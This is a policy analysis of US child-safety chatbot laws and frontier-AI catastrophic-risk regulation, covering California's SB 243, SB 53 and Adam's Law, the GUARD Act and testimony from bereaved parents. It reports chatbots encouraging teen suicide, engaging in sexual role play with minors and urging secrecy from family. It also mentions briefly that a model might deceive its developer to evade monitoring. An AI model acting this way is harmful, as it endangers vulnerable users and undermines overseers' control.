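# Do child-safety and consumer-harm campaigns help or hinder policy on catastrophic AI risk?

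## Two kinds of AI regulation and how they could affect each other

AI regulation in the United States covers many subjects, from hiring software to synthetic actors in advertisements. Two branches of it are meant to keep people from getting hurt.

One kind of AI regulation protects people who use chatbots, especially minors. It targets chatbots that encourage self-harm, hold sexual conversations with children or make users emotionally dependent. Many of its rules apply to companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or confidant, whether by design or because people use them that way.

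The other branch deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large-scale damage, for example from a weapon that someone builds with AI's help or from AI that escapes human control. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. Frontier oversight means rules for the developers of these models, such as requirements for safety plans, incident reports and audits, and, in stronger proposals, a power to stop a release.

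Often the same firm falls under both. OpenAI trains frontier models and also runs ChatGPT, which some teenagers confide in. The evidence behind the two agendas differs, because child-safety campaigners can name victims while frontier oversight is largely about disasters that have not happened. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe "considerable uncertainty and disagreement" over how to measure frontier risks and when they will arise. They argue that a frontier law's main task, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public find out.

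### Rules before harm and liability after it

A legislature can let people sue after an injury, so that the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful. It can also use ex ante regulation, which sets rules a company must satisfy before or while it sells a product, such as testing it before release or publishing a safety plan. Liability needs a victim, a court and a defendant able to pay. It can work when one family loses a child, but it works much less well for a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns and companies would learn to be careful too late. Advocates of frontier oversight therefore focus mostly on ex ante rules, while child-safety advocates use both approaches.

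A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It is open-ended, because what counts as reasonable can change as the technology does. A narrow product fix, at the other extreme, is a rule or company change limited to one feature, one harm or one group of users, such as an age check or parental controls.

California came close to imposing a duty of care on frontier developers in 2024. Senate Bill (SB) 1047, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, would have required developers to have safety plans and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state could have sued for damages if a developer breached that duty and such harm followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set stringent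 standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. Its successor, SB 53, kept the safety plans but dropped the duty, and mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, which are not binding.

### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

Congress can pass laws for the whole country. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It can also open a 6(b) study, an inquiry that compels companies to answer questions without accusing them of breaking the law. Each state has a legislature and an attorney general (AG), its chief law officer, who can sue companies under the state's consumer-protection law. Courts decide the cases that these officials and private citizens bring.

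States have been more active than the federal government in making AI law. By October 2025, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), some states were working on frontier-model bills while others took up companion chatbots. The federal government has leaned toward self-regulation. At the end of September 2026, leading AI executives met President Trump to endorse that approach, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

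Much of the fighting is therefore over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A preemption rule may contain a carve-out, an exception that leaves certain state laws standing, such as those on child safety. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets a state office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. SB 53 in turn overrides any city or county rule from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

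The main events took place within about a year and a half. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1. By then, parents had begun to sue AI companies over the deaths of teenagers who had talked to chatbots. In August and September 2025, state attorneys general wrote to the companies and the Federal Trade Commission opened a 6(b) study. California enacted SB 53 on September 29 and its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, on October 13. Many more chatbot bills followed in 2026, and on September 10 Governor Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher 2026).

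### One company under two California laws

OpenAI is a good test case because both statutes plausibly cover it. SB 243, whose enacted text appears in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), applies to an "operator" of any size that makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A companion chatbot is a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions.

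Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that it is uncertain whether this definition covers general-purpose products, a category that includes ChatGPT. The exclusions do not help OpenAI much, since they exempt bots that people use *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A court could disagree, but the legislature fairly clearly considers ChatGPT covered, because a 2026 law that uses the same definition is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT.

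SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The fuller duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers the law targets. The compute threshold can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly falls below the threshold. A state department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

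The two laws, both in force since January 1, 2026, compare as follows for a company of OpenAI's size.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content for minors; taking a chatbot for a person | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Must publish | Its suicide and self-harm protocol; a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model |
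| Must report | Yearly from July 2027, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Risk summaries, normally every three months, and serious incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can sue | Anyone whom a violation injures | The AG alone |
| Price of a violation | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and court orders | A civil penalty of up to $1 million |

Suppose OpenAI puts a new frontier model into ChatGPT. SB 53 requires it to publish, by the time of release, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must already have a framework that describes how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from using models inside the company. OpenAI writes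 this framework itself and does not need the state to approve it, and the law gives no official the power to hold back the release. But failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

Under SB 243, OpenAI can let its chatbot talk to users, whether adults or children, only if it has a suicide protocol, which must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If OpenAI *knows* that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. The act doesn't require OpenAI to find out anyone's age or to complete any paperwork on the day of a release.

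If a violation of SB 243 injures a teenager, the teenager or the family may have a claim, but the law doesn't require OpenAI to report the injury, or even a death. OpenAI's yearly report under the law gives the number of crisis referrals and describes its protocols, but doesn't cover outcomes. SB 53 does require incident reports, but only for a short list of incidents. They are due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The list includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model giving someone expert help with a biological weapon would not by itself qualify if no harm resulted.

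The two laws overlap in method. Both make a company write down a safety procedure, publish an account of it and send regular information to a state office, but the offices are different and the contents have little in common. A suicide falls far short of SB 53's 50-person threshold. SB 53 could conceivably still apply, because its list of reportable incidents includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims and no definition of loss of control. But applying that to a chatbot that failed a suicidal user would be a bold reading of a law about catastrophes. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is similarly limited. It protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents, so an employee who works only on child safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

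### What Adam's Law adds

The law that bears Raine's name, SB 1119 of 2026, brings the child-safety side much closer to the design of frontier oversight. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors and puts a far longer list in their place. Operators must determine users' ages or else give everyone most of the protections meant for children. A child's account starts with limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. (Read alone, the act removes the old duties on January 1, 2027, when California statutes ordinarily take effect, and most of the new ones start six months later.)

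From July 2027, before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it identifies. Because the act defines those risks by what is reasonably foreseeable, this requirement comes close to a duty of care. SB 1047 would have created roughly the same kind of obligation for catastrophes, but SB 53 left it out.

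Audit requirements have a similar history. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analyses of earlier drafts, *SB 53* and *SB 243*, describe yearly third-party audits from 2030 in the first bill and regular third-party audits of chatbots in the second. Neither requirement is in the final text. Adam's Law restored audits, but only for child safety. Companies with at least $500 million in revenue, the figure SB 53 also uses, need an independent audit by 2029, and smaller companies need one by 2032. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, know of no other American companion-chatbot law with such a requirement. For catastrophic risk, OpenAI still only has to describe how it uses outside assessors.

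The penalties are also larger than they look, because they apply per child. The Attorney General and other public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An intentional violation that affects 67 children can therefore bring a larger penalty than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over violations of some of the duties.

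### Four claims to test

The disagreement about whether child-safety campaigns help or hinder frontier oversight comes down to four claims, each of which evidence could support or undermine.

1. Child-safety work creates legal precedents that frontier oversight can use. These may be court rulings, for instance that a chatbot is a product whose maker is liable for its design, or statutes that legislators later adapt. The claim is in trouble if the rulings and statutes depend on facts peculiar to children.
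2. It builds enforcement capacity: investigators, technical staff, auditors and legal powers. The test is whether the same offices could turn these on a frontier developer over catastrophic risk. California's AG, who enforces both SB 53 and Adam's Law, is an obvious place to look. So is the state's new registry of AI auditors, due by 2029, because Xinhua's account of the law describes audits of compliance with state law in general.
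3. It builds political support. People who came to AI policy through harm to children, whether voters, legislators or organizations, would have to go on to back frontier oversight. Polls and roll-call votes bear on this.
4. It takes frontier oversight's place on the agenda. Legislators have limited time, and a chatbot law lets them tell voters that they have acted on AI. Signs of this would be frontier bills that stall while chatbot bills pass, or deals in which companies accept rules for minors in exchange for freedom from other rules.

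These claims can all be true. An attorney general's office might hire engineers to investigate chatbots in the same year that a legislature drops a frontier bill for lack of time. The claim about the agenda is the hardest to test, because it depends on what legislators would have done otherwise. California enacted SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart, so one kind of law does not always displace the other. The return of audit requirements for children alone is harder to interpret. It could be a trial run for frontier audits, or the legislature may be unwilling to require audits beyond child safety.

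## What parents and child-safety groups are asking for

The parents who lead the campaign on chatbots got involved after their own children were harmed, and they want to protect other children. Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Orlando, Florida, was among the first. Her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, at 14, after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Matthew and Maria Raine of Orange County, California, lost their son Adam, 16, in April 2025. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). Garcia and the Raines sued the companies concerned and have also taken their case to Congress.

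### The September 2025 hearing

On September 16, 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, along with a Texas mother who used the name Jane Doe (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Garcia told the senators that chatbots had drawn Sewell into sexual role play and posed as licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him it was an AI or that he should talk to a person.

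Raine said ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant within a few months. By his count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and it discouraged Adam from letting his family find out what he was planning. Doe's son survived but was living in a residential treatment center under constant monitoring. She said he began harming himself within months of downloading Character.AI, which Apple's app store then rated for ages 12 and up.

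Raine's only request was that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. He also accused the company of squeezing months of safety testing into one week to beat its competitors to market. Advocates of frontier oversight make a similar complaint. Raine's request goes beyond anything in California's SB 53, because it would keep a model off the market until its maker can vouch for it.

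Two professionals also testified. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association asked for privacy protection by default for minors and a ban on chatbots that pose as therapists. Robbie Torney represented Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates apps and other media for families. Among other things, he asked Congress to protect the right of states to make their own AI policies, which had little to do with children in particular.

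The campaign has since gained money and organization. Common Sense Media and OpenAI have jointly backed a California ballot measure. In March 2026 a new coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, introduced itself with a video of parents' testimony to Congress. Macias (2026) reports in *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* that the coalition expected to spend at least eight figures within the year. It leans conservative. Brad Littlejohn of the think tank American Compass chairs its policy council, which includes representatives of the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The coalition's chief executive, Janet Kelly, says AI can be good for children if companies build it well, and she wants policymakers to consider workers and creators too.

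### From parental controls to testing before release

The campaign's demands range from single features to the way companies develop their products. The narrowest demand is for parental controls. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously passed a package of child-safety bills that would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" for managing a child's chatbot use, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026).

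Parents at the hearing had reason to doubt that parental controls are enough. Doe had limited her son's screen time, used parental controls and kept him off social media. But these were general restrictions, and controls inside the chatbot, which alert a parent to what a child is discussing, might work better. Torney testified that parents could not even turn off Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook.

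A ban on companion chatbots for minors, which depends on age checks, goes further. It is the core of the GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act). Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who had chaired the hearing, introduced the bill on October 28, 2025, with Garcia and other parents present, as described in Fox News' *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide*. The bill has 20 sponsors from both parties.

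The GUARD Act would bar companies from letting anyone under 18 use an AI companion. All chatbots would have to disclose to users of any age that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Senator Hawley's office (2026), in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, adds that companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence.

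The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) prints the original bill together with the Judiciary Committee's version, which rewrote much of it. The original would have required every chatbot user to open an account and prove their age, and companies would have had to freeze existing accounts until the users did so. The new version concentrates on companion chatbots. The original counted a chatbot as a companion if it was *designed* to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, but the new version requires only that it simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction while, for example, the user makes "emotional disclosures" to it.

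Under the old definition, OpenAI could have argued that it had designed ChatGPT as a general assistant, not a friend. The new definition depends on how the chatbot behaves, so it would plausibly cover ChatGPT as Adam Raine used it.

The committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, after what Hawley described to Fox News as a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*). On May 11 the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, reported the bill to the full Senate, which put it on the calendar for a possible floor vote.

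The right to sue is broader still, because it need not be tied to one feature or type of chatbot. At the hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Richard Durbin, promoted the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their systems cause. As Durbin described it, the right would not be limited to children. He said the quickest way to solve the problem was to give victims a day in court.

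Parents also want their lawsuits heard in court. Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration, citing a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. In November 2026 Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill against such clauses when a minor is harmed online. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that another of their bills, now part of the Senate's draft of the annual defense act, would let more victims of abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. That bill is mainly about sexual exploitation on platforms such as Roblox, so it may not help a family whose child became dependent on a chatbot.

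Of these groups' requests, independent testing before release is the closest to oversight of frontier AI. Doe asked for safety tests and third-party certification of AI products before they reach children, and compared them to seat belts. Torney wanted mandatory testing and public reporting of failures, particularly on platforms open to minors. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a bill with similar measures, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June 2026. It would require companies to assess risks before offering a chatbot to children and to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). These requirements resemble those in California's Adam's Law.

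Soon after the hearing, IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* described growing common ground between children's advocates and the AI-safety field. They mostly share an interest in method, but a test of how a chatbot answers a suicidal 14-year-old doesn't show whether the underlying model can help build a weapon, and the two tests need different experts. Access for independent testers is a more practical overlap. Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, told senators that companies' terms of service create legal uncertainty for these testers. A law that protected good-faith testing could help researchers working on either problem.

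### How strong the evidence of harm is

*Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Keesing and Sunderland, 2025) reports Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teens had used a companion chatbot at least once, and about a third relied on them for social interaction or relationships. Torney put this less carefully, telling the senators that three in four teens were "already using" them. The one-third figure is the better guide to how many could be vulnerable, though relying on a chatbot for company is not in itself an injury.

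There is good evidence that chatbots have behaved dangerously. Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine used accounts posing as teenagers, some aged 14, to bring up suicide and eating disorders. Meta AI gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide, and in one it proposed that it and the user die together. Torney said *The Washington Post* had independently verified several of the findings. But testers choose their prompts to find failures, so their results cannot show how often real teenagers get such responses or what happens afterwards.

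The transcripts that parents found are unusually direct evidence because they preserve what the chatbot wrote and when. The exchanges Raine read out make it easy to see why he is certain that ChatGPT "took his life". But transcripts can't show whether a child would have lived without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

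In his written statement, Raine also cited an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves (Raine 2025, in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). The estimate measures exposure. It includes people who would have died anyway and leaves out anyone a conversation helped.

Prinstein argued that chatbots may interfere with adolescents' development. He said that adolescents are very sensitive to social feedback, that chatbots agree with almost everything, and that young people who don't practice handling disagreement may fail to learn skills that protect their health for decades. Each step is plausible, but the research he referred to for the last one concerns social skills in general. None of the five opening statements cited a study that compared young chatbot users with similar nonusers. To estimate the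 effect of chatbots, researchers would need to follow both groups over time, starting before the users first tried a chatbot.

How much this gap matters depends on the demand. Nobody needs a population study to conclude that a chatbot should not encourage a child to die, and a company can test for that behavior and fix it. A ban on companion chatbots for everyone under 18 is harder to justify on the same evidence, because the case for it depends on ordinary use doing more harm than good.

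### The moral-panic objection

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, Ambrose (2026) argues that the campaign fits an old pattern in which every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children. Ambrose warns lawmakers against "moral panic". With nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states by August 2026, Ambrose expects conflicting rules that burden companies without making children much safer.

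Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and other cases "establish a clear need" for effective rules, so the dispute is mostly about which rules to adopt. Ambrose favors parental controls, standards for conversations about suicide and a "child flag", which lets parents mark a device as a child's so that apps can block age-restricted content. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, legal time limits and what the report calls scapegoating sycophancy (chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users).

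The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, is more worried about privacy and speech. The GUARD Act requires adults to prove their age so that minors can be kept out, for instance through financial records or a verified account with the maker of their phone's operating system. Millions of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank, and others may stay away because they don't want to hand over this data. EFF also thinks some children would lose something useful. An isolated teenager might practice conversation with a companion, and a parent on military deployment might set up an AI storyteller for a child at home.

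EFF acknowledges that the committee narrowed the bill but finds the new definition vague enough to cover a customer-service bot that responds kindly to a frustrated caller. The maximum penalty has risen from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, and EFF expects cautious companies to shut minors out of more than the law requires. EFF also doesn't accept parental controls as the obvious compromise. Its complaint about the CHATBOT Act is the title of Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

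The campaigners' best reply to the argument that parents are responsible is that parental controls can fail even when parents use them. Jennie DeSerio had used every child control she could find, but her son Mason died by suicide in 2022 after TikTok's algorithm sent him a stream of videos about it. "There is not a parent in America that can outsmart an algorithm," she told the Deseret News. The child flag alone would not have helped Doe's son. He downloaded an app rated for 12-year-olds, so the law would also have had to require the app to treat its content as unsuitable for him.

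Utah voters seem to support both parental responsibility and AI regulation. In a survey by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, 80% said that monitoring a child's AI use is primarily the parents' job, and 87% wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses.

On free speech, Garcia argued that an adult who sent a child the messages her son received would go to prison, and that a company should not escape responsibility just because a machine wrote them. Her argument is strong for sexual messages to minors, but it doesn't address a law that keeps a 17-year-old from all AI companions, including harmless ones.

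Privacy is the hardest objection for supporters of the GUARD Act to answer. The original text would have let companies collect only the minimum data needed and banned them from selling or sharing it. These safeguards reduce the risk of a leak, but adults would still have to identify themselves to talk to an AI companion. Requiring companies to test chatbots and fix dangerous responses avoids most of this problem, because it can protect users without identifying them.

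### Parents who campaigned for frontier laws

Some parents have lobbied for oversight of frontier AI as well as chatbots. The clearest example is their support for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in 2025. Under the act, the largest developers would have to write and follow safety protocols, test for extreme risks and report serious incidents to the state's attorney general. On December 12, 2025, a group of parents wrote to urge Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the act as passed.

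Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push for Gov. Hochul* (2025) quotes a report in *The Verge* that correctly put the group at more than 150 parents. Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, has published the letter, which has 159 names. Nearly all are a first name and an initial, and 37 give no hometown. The signatories describe themselves as New York parents, "some of whom" had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, but the list doesn't show how many.

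The parents' letter gives three examples of a "catastrophic failure mode" that would oblige a company to hold back a model: encouraging self-harm in minors, helping to produce bioweapons and evading its own safety checks. It is doubtful that the act covers the first example, since the parents themselves described the act as dealing with extreme risks and mass harm. The example makes more sense as politics, because the parents had watched social media companies resist regulation while children suffered and expected the same companies to keep dangerous failures secret again. Hochul signed the act a week after the letter, on December 19 (New York Law Journal, 2025), but she had agreed changes to it with legislators, so the parents did not get the unamended law they had asked for.

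DeSerio led a similar effort in Utah in early 2026. House Bill 286 would have required frontier developers to publish risk assessments and child-protection plans and to report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $3 million. After the White House said it opposed the bill, DeSerio and eight other parents of children who had died or been harmed asked the state's leaders to revive it, calling it one of the most important AI safety bills in the country.

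These letters show real support for frontier oversight from people who came to the subject through harm to children, but the evidence is modest. Signing a letter takes little effort, and both bills came with an argument about children, so it is hard to know how many of the parents would campaign for a law that dealt only with weapons or loss of control. Utah's House speaker, Mike Schultz, did distinguish between protecting children and the rest of House Bill 286. He told the Deseret News that the bill would probably not get a floor vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids".

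## The case that child safety opens the way to frontier oversight

Schultz objected that House Bill 286 did more than protect children, but some advocates like such bills for that reason. They think child safety and frontier oversight need many of the same legal mechanisms, so a legislature that creates them for child safety has already done part of the work for frontier oversight.

Arnold and Toner (2024) made the general argument in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, a year before parents testified to the Senate. They described a feud between "doomers", who fear an AI catastrophe, and "ethicists", who worry about present harms such as surveillance and bad conditions for data workers. They argued that both camps need officials who understand AI, better ways to measure what it can do, independent audits, a public record of incidents, disclosure by developers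 and clear liability. Neither camp has to accept the other's view of which danger is greater, and their quarrel helps industry lobbyists. Child safety may suit this argument better than the causes they had in mind. They noted that the ethicists' concerns echoed those of the left, but the GUARD Act has sponsors in both parties.

### Regulating the harm or the process

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* applies the argument to children. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, compares a chatbot to a car seat, which has to be tested and which nobody should use if it fails. Weiss thinks that if testers asked more broadly what harm a product does and how to stop it, the benefits would reach well beyond children. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist and child safety expert at the London School of Economics, prefers regulating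 the development process to regulating harms, because it can also cover risks that nobody has thought of yet.

Max Tegmark makes a similar point about AI in general. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. In a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he used the example of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He argued that a law against medicines that cause missing limbs would not stop the next drug from damaging the kidneys. Regulators instead make companies run trials that look for all kinds of side effects. By that reasoning, a ban on chatbots that encourage suicide is the wrong kind of law, and child-safety campaigns help frontier oversight only when they win a general requirement that companies test their AI systems for harm.

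Tegmark's opponent, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and co-author of *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, replied that AI is so general that its regulator would need either a very narrow remit or very broad authority. He expected democratic politics to produce broad authority, perhaps with a rule that models must not cause job losses. A legislature can avoid this by listing the harms companies must test for, but then someone has to persuade it to include catastrophic risk.

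California's AB 1064 shows how easily a bill can lose its general provisions. Weiss preferred the original version, which would have required AI developers to have their products audited for safety. The California Legislature's summary describes an early text that created a standards board to write criteria for rating products' risk. Later amendments narrowed the bill to companion chatbots that foreseeably behave in the most harmful ways, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), and Newsom vetoed the narrowed bill. Adam's Law brought audits back a year later, but again only for companion chatbots.

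### What a child-safety audit would miss

The most ambitious plan for testing chatbots for child safety comes from the Future of Life Institute, which is better known for its work on catastrophic risk. Its *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would have a state agency assign each company an evaluator with no financial ties to it and pay the evaluator from a special fund. The company would have to provide all the systems, documents and staff needed for the evaluation. Evaluators would simulate minors of various ages in long conversations, including some who try to get around the safeguards. No chatbot could go on the market until the evaluator had certified it, and any substantive change, such as new model weights, would require a new evaluation.

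Such an audit would almost certainly not detect a model that helps people build biological weapons. The bill lists five kinds of harm to minors: damage to mental health, physical harm, misuse of data, design unsuited to their age and financial exploitation. Physical harm includes violence toward others, so an evaluator might check whether the chatbot helps a teenager plan an attack. But a tester who poses as a lonely 14-year-old to check whether the chatbot will engage in sexual role play has no reason to ask about pathogens, and a child psychologist could not judge whether the chatbot's instructions would work.

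The two tests also need different thresholds. A model fails a child-safety test if it engages in any sexual role play with a child. Help with a weapon is a matter of degree, so evaluators have to know which steps are difficult and whether the model offers more than an attacker could find elsewhere. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (House Bill 286, 2026) includes that comparison in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. A child-safety test doesn't need this exception, because giving a child a suicide method is no safer when the information is publicly available.

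Child-safety and frontier audits also differ in what they can safely publish. The institute's bill would make every evaluation report public, which is useful to parents, but a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards against helping to build weapons could help an attacker. House Bill 286 let developers redact documents to protect public safety and national security. A child-safety audit also examines only the chatbot that the public uses, so it would miss the dangers of stolen weights or of a model used only inside the company.

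The legal framework does carry over: access for evaluators the company doesn't choose, a duty to retest when the model changes, and the power to stop a release. A state that had all this for child safety could add weapons by amending the list of harms and hiring different experts. Adam's Law offers less to build on. According to the California Legislature's summary of the June 2026 version of the bill, auditors report on whether a company has adopted and followed policies that comply with the act. They could do that well and learn almost nothing about the model's capabilities in biology.

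Another argument is that the two dangers have a common cause. An essay from Imagining the Digital Future asks how anyone could control an AI more capable than humans if companies can't reliably stop a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old to kill himself. The inference is reasonable, because a company that can't stop its model from doing something the company plainly doesn't want has a control problem that could matter elsewhere. Success in preventing such responses is weaker evidence about other dangers, since a developer could train a model to respond well to suicidal teenagers and leave its knowledge of weapons untouched.

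### Incident reports, whistleblowers and liability

People outside an AI company can report harm to children, because parents can read their children's conversations with chatbots. An earlier version of Adam's Law directed the attorney general to set up a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots (California Legislature). The federal *SAFE KIDS Act* would have the FTC create a public reporting system within 180 days (Office of Senator Curtis, 2026). Neither would help much in detecting stolen weights or a model that deceives its developer. Only insiders are likely to notice those, so a law has to require companies to report them.

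House Bill 286 would have required companies to report both child safety incidents and critical incidents to the same state office within 15 days, but it still needed separate definitions for them. It defined a child safety incident as AI behavior toward a minor that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress. Its definition of critical incidents was essentially the one in California's SB 53.

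Whistleblower protection is the easiest measure to extend from child safety to catastrophic risk, because an employee can lose their job for reporting either kind of danger. The law only has to define protected employees by where they work rather than by the risk they work on. House Bill 286 had one whistleblower chapter for both public safety and child protection. Unlike SB 53's whistleblower protections, it covered everyone who worked for a frontier developer.

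Liability can serve both agendas too. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes that states treat frontier models as products, and its examples of harm include a child's suicide and a terrorist's biological weapon. The same rule would cover both, although a developer might be unable to pay for the damage from a biological attack.

### Sharing an enforcer

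If one office enforces both child-safety and frontier rules, what its investigators learn about a company in a chatbot case could help them in a frontier case. The office would need legal authority over both subjects and money it may spend on both. The Safe AI for Kids Act would not meet the funding condition, because its fund pays for staff who enforce child-safety rules. House Bill 286 would have put penalties from its child-safety and frontier provisions into one account. With the legislature's approval, the attorney general could have used that account to hire advisers who are experts in frontier models.

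In California, some of the help may go the other way, from frontier oversight to child safety. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent AI assessments. Its author justified the bill by citing the "real threats to humanity" from the most powerful systems, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The July version, as the California State Assembly described it, covered checks that a system complies with state law as well as assessments against an "advanced safety standard". That version would also have given the role of its planned AI safety commission to an e-safety commission if a separate bill created one.

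Adam's Law requires audits and SB 53 doesn't, so child-safety work could pay for a profession of AI auditors to develop, and frontier oversight could later draw on it. But audit firms can earn enough from compliance checks to stay in business without hiring the specialists frontier oversight would need, such as biologists.

### Allies, and a change of subject

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk have good reason to look for allies. The public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Megan Garcia has endorsed the Future of Life Institute's children's bill and spoken for the institute's Protect What's Human campaign. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the campaign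 could spend up to $8 million. The campaign began in five states, including Iowa and Kentucky, and its message covers jobs and family life as well as safety.

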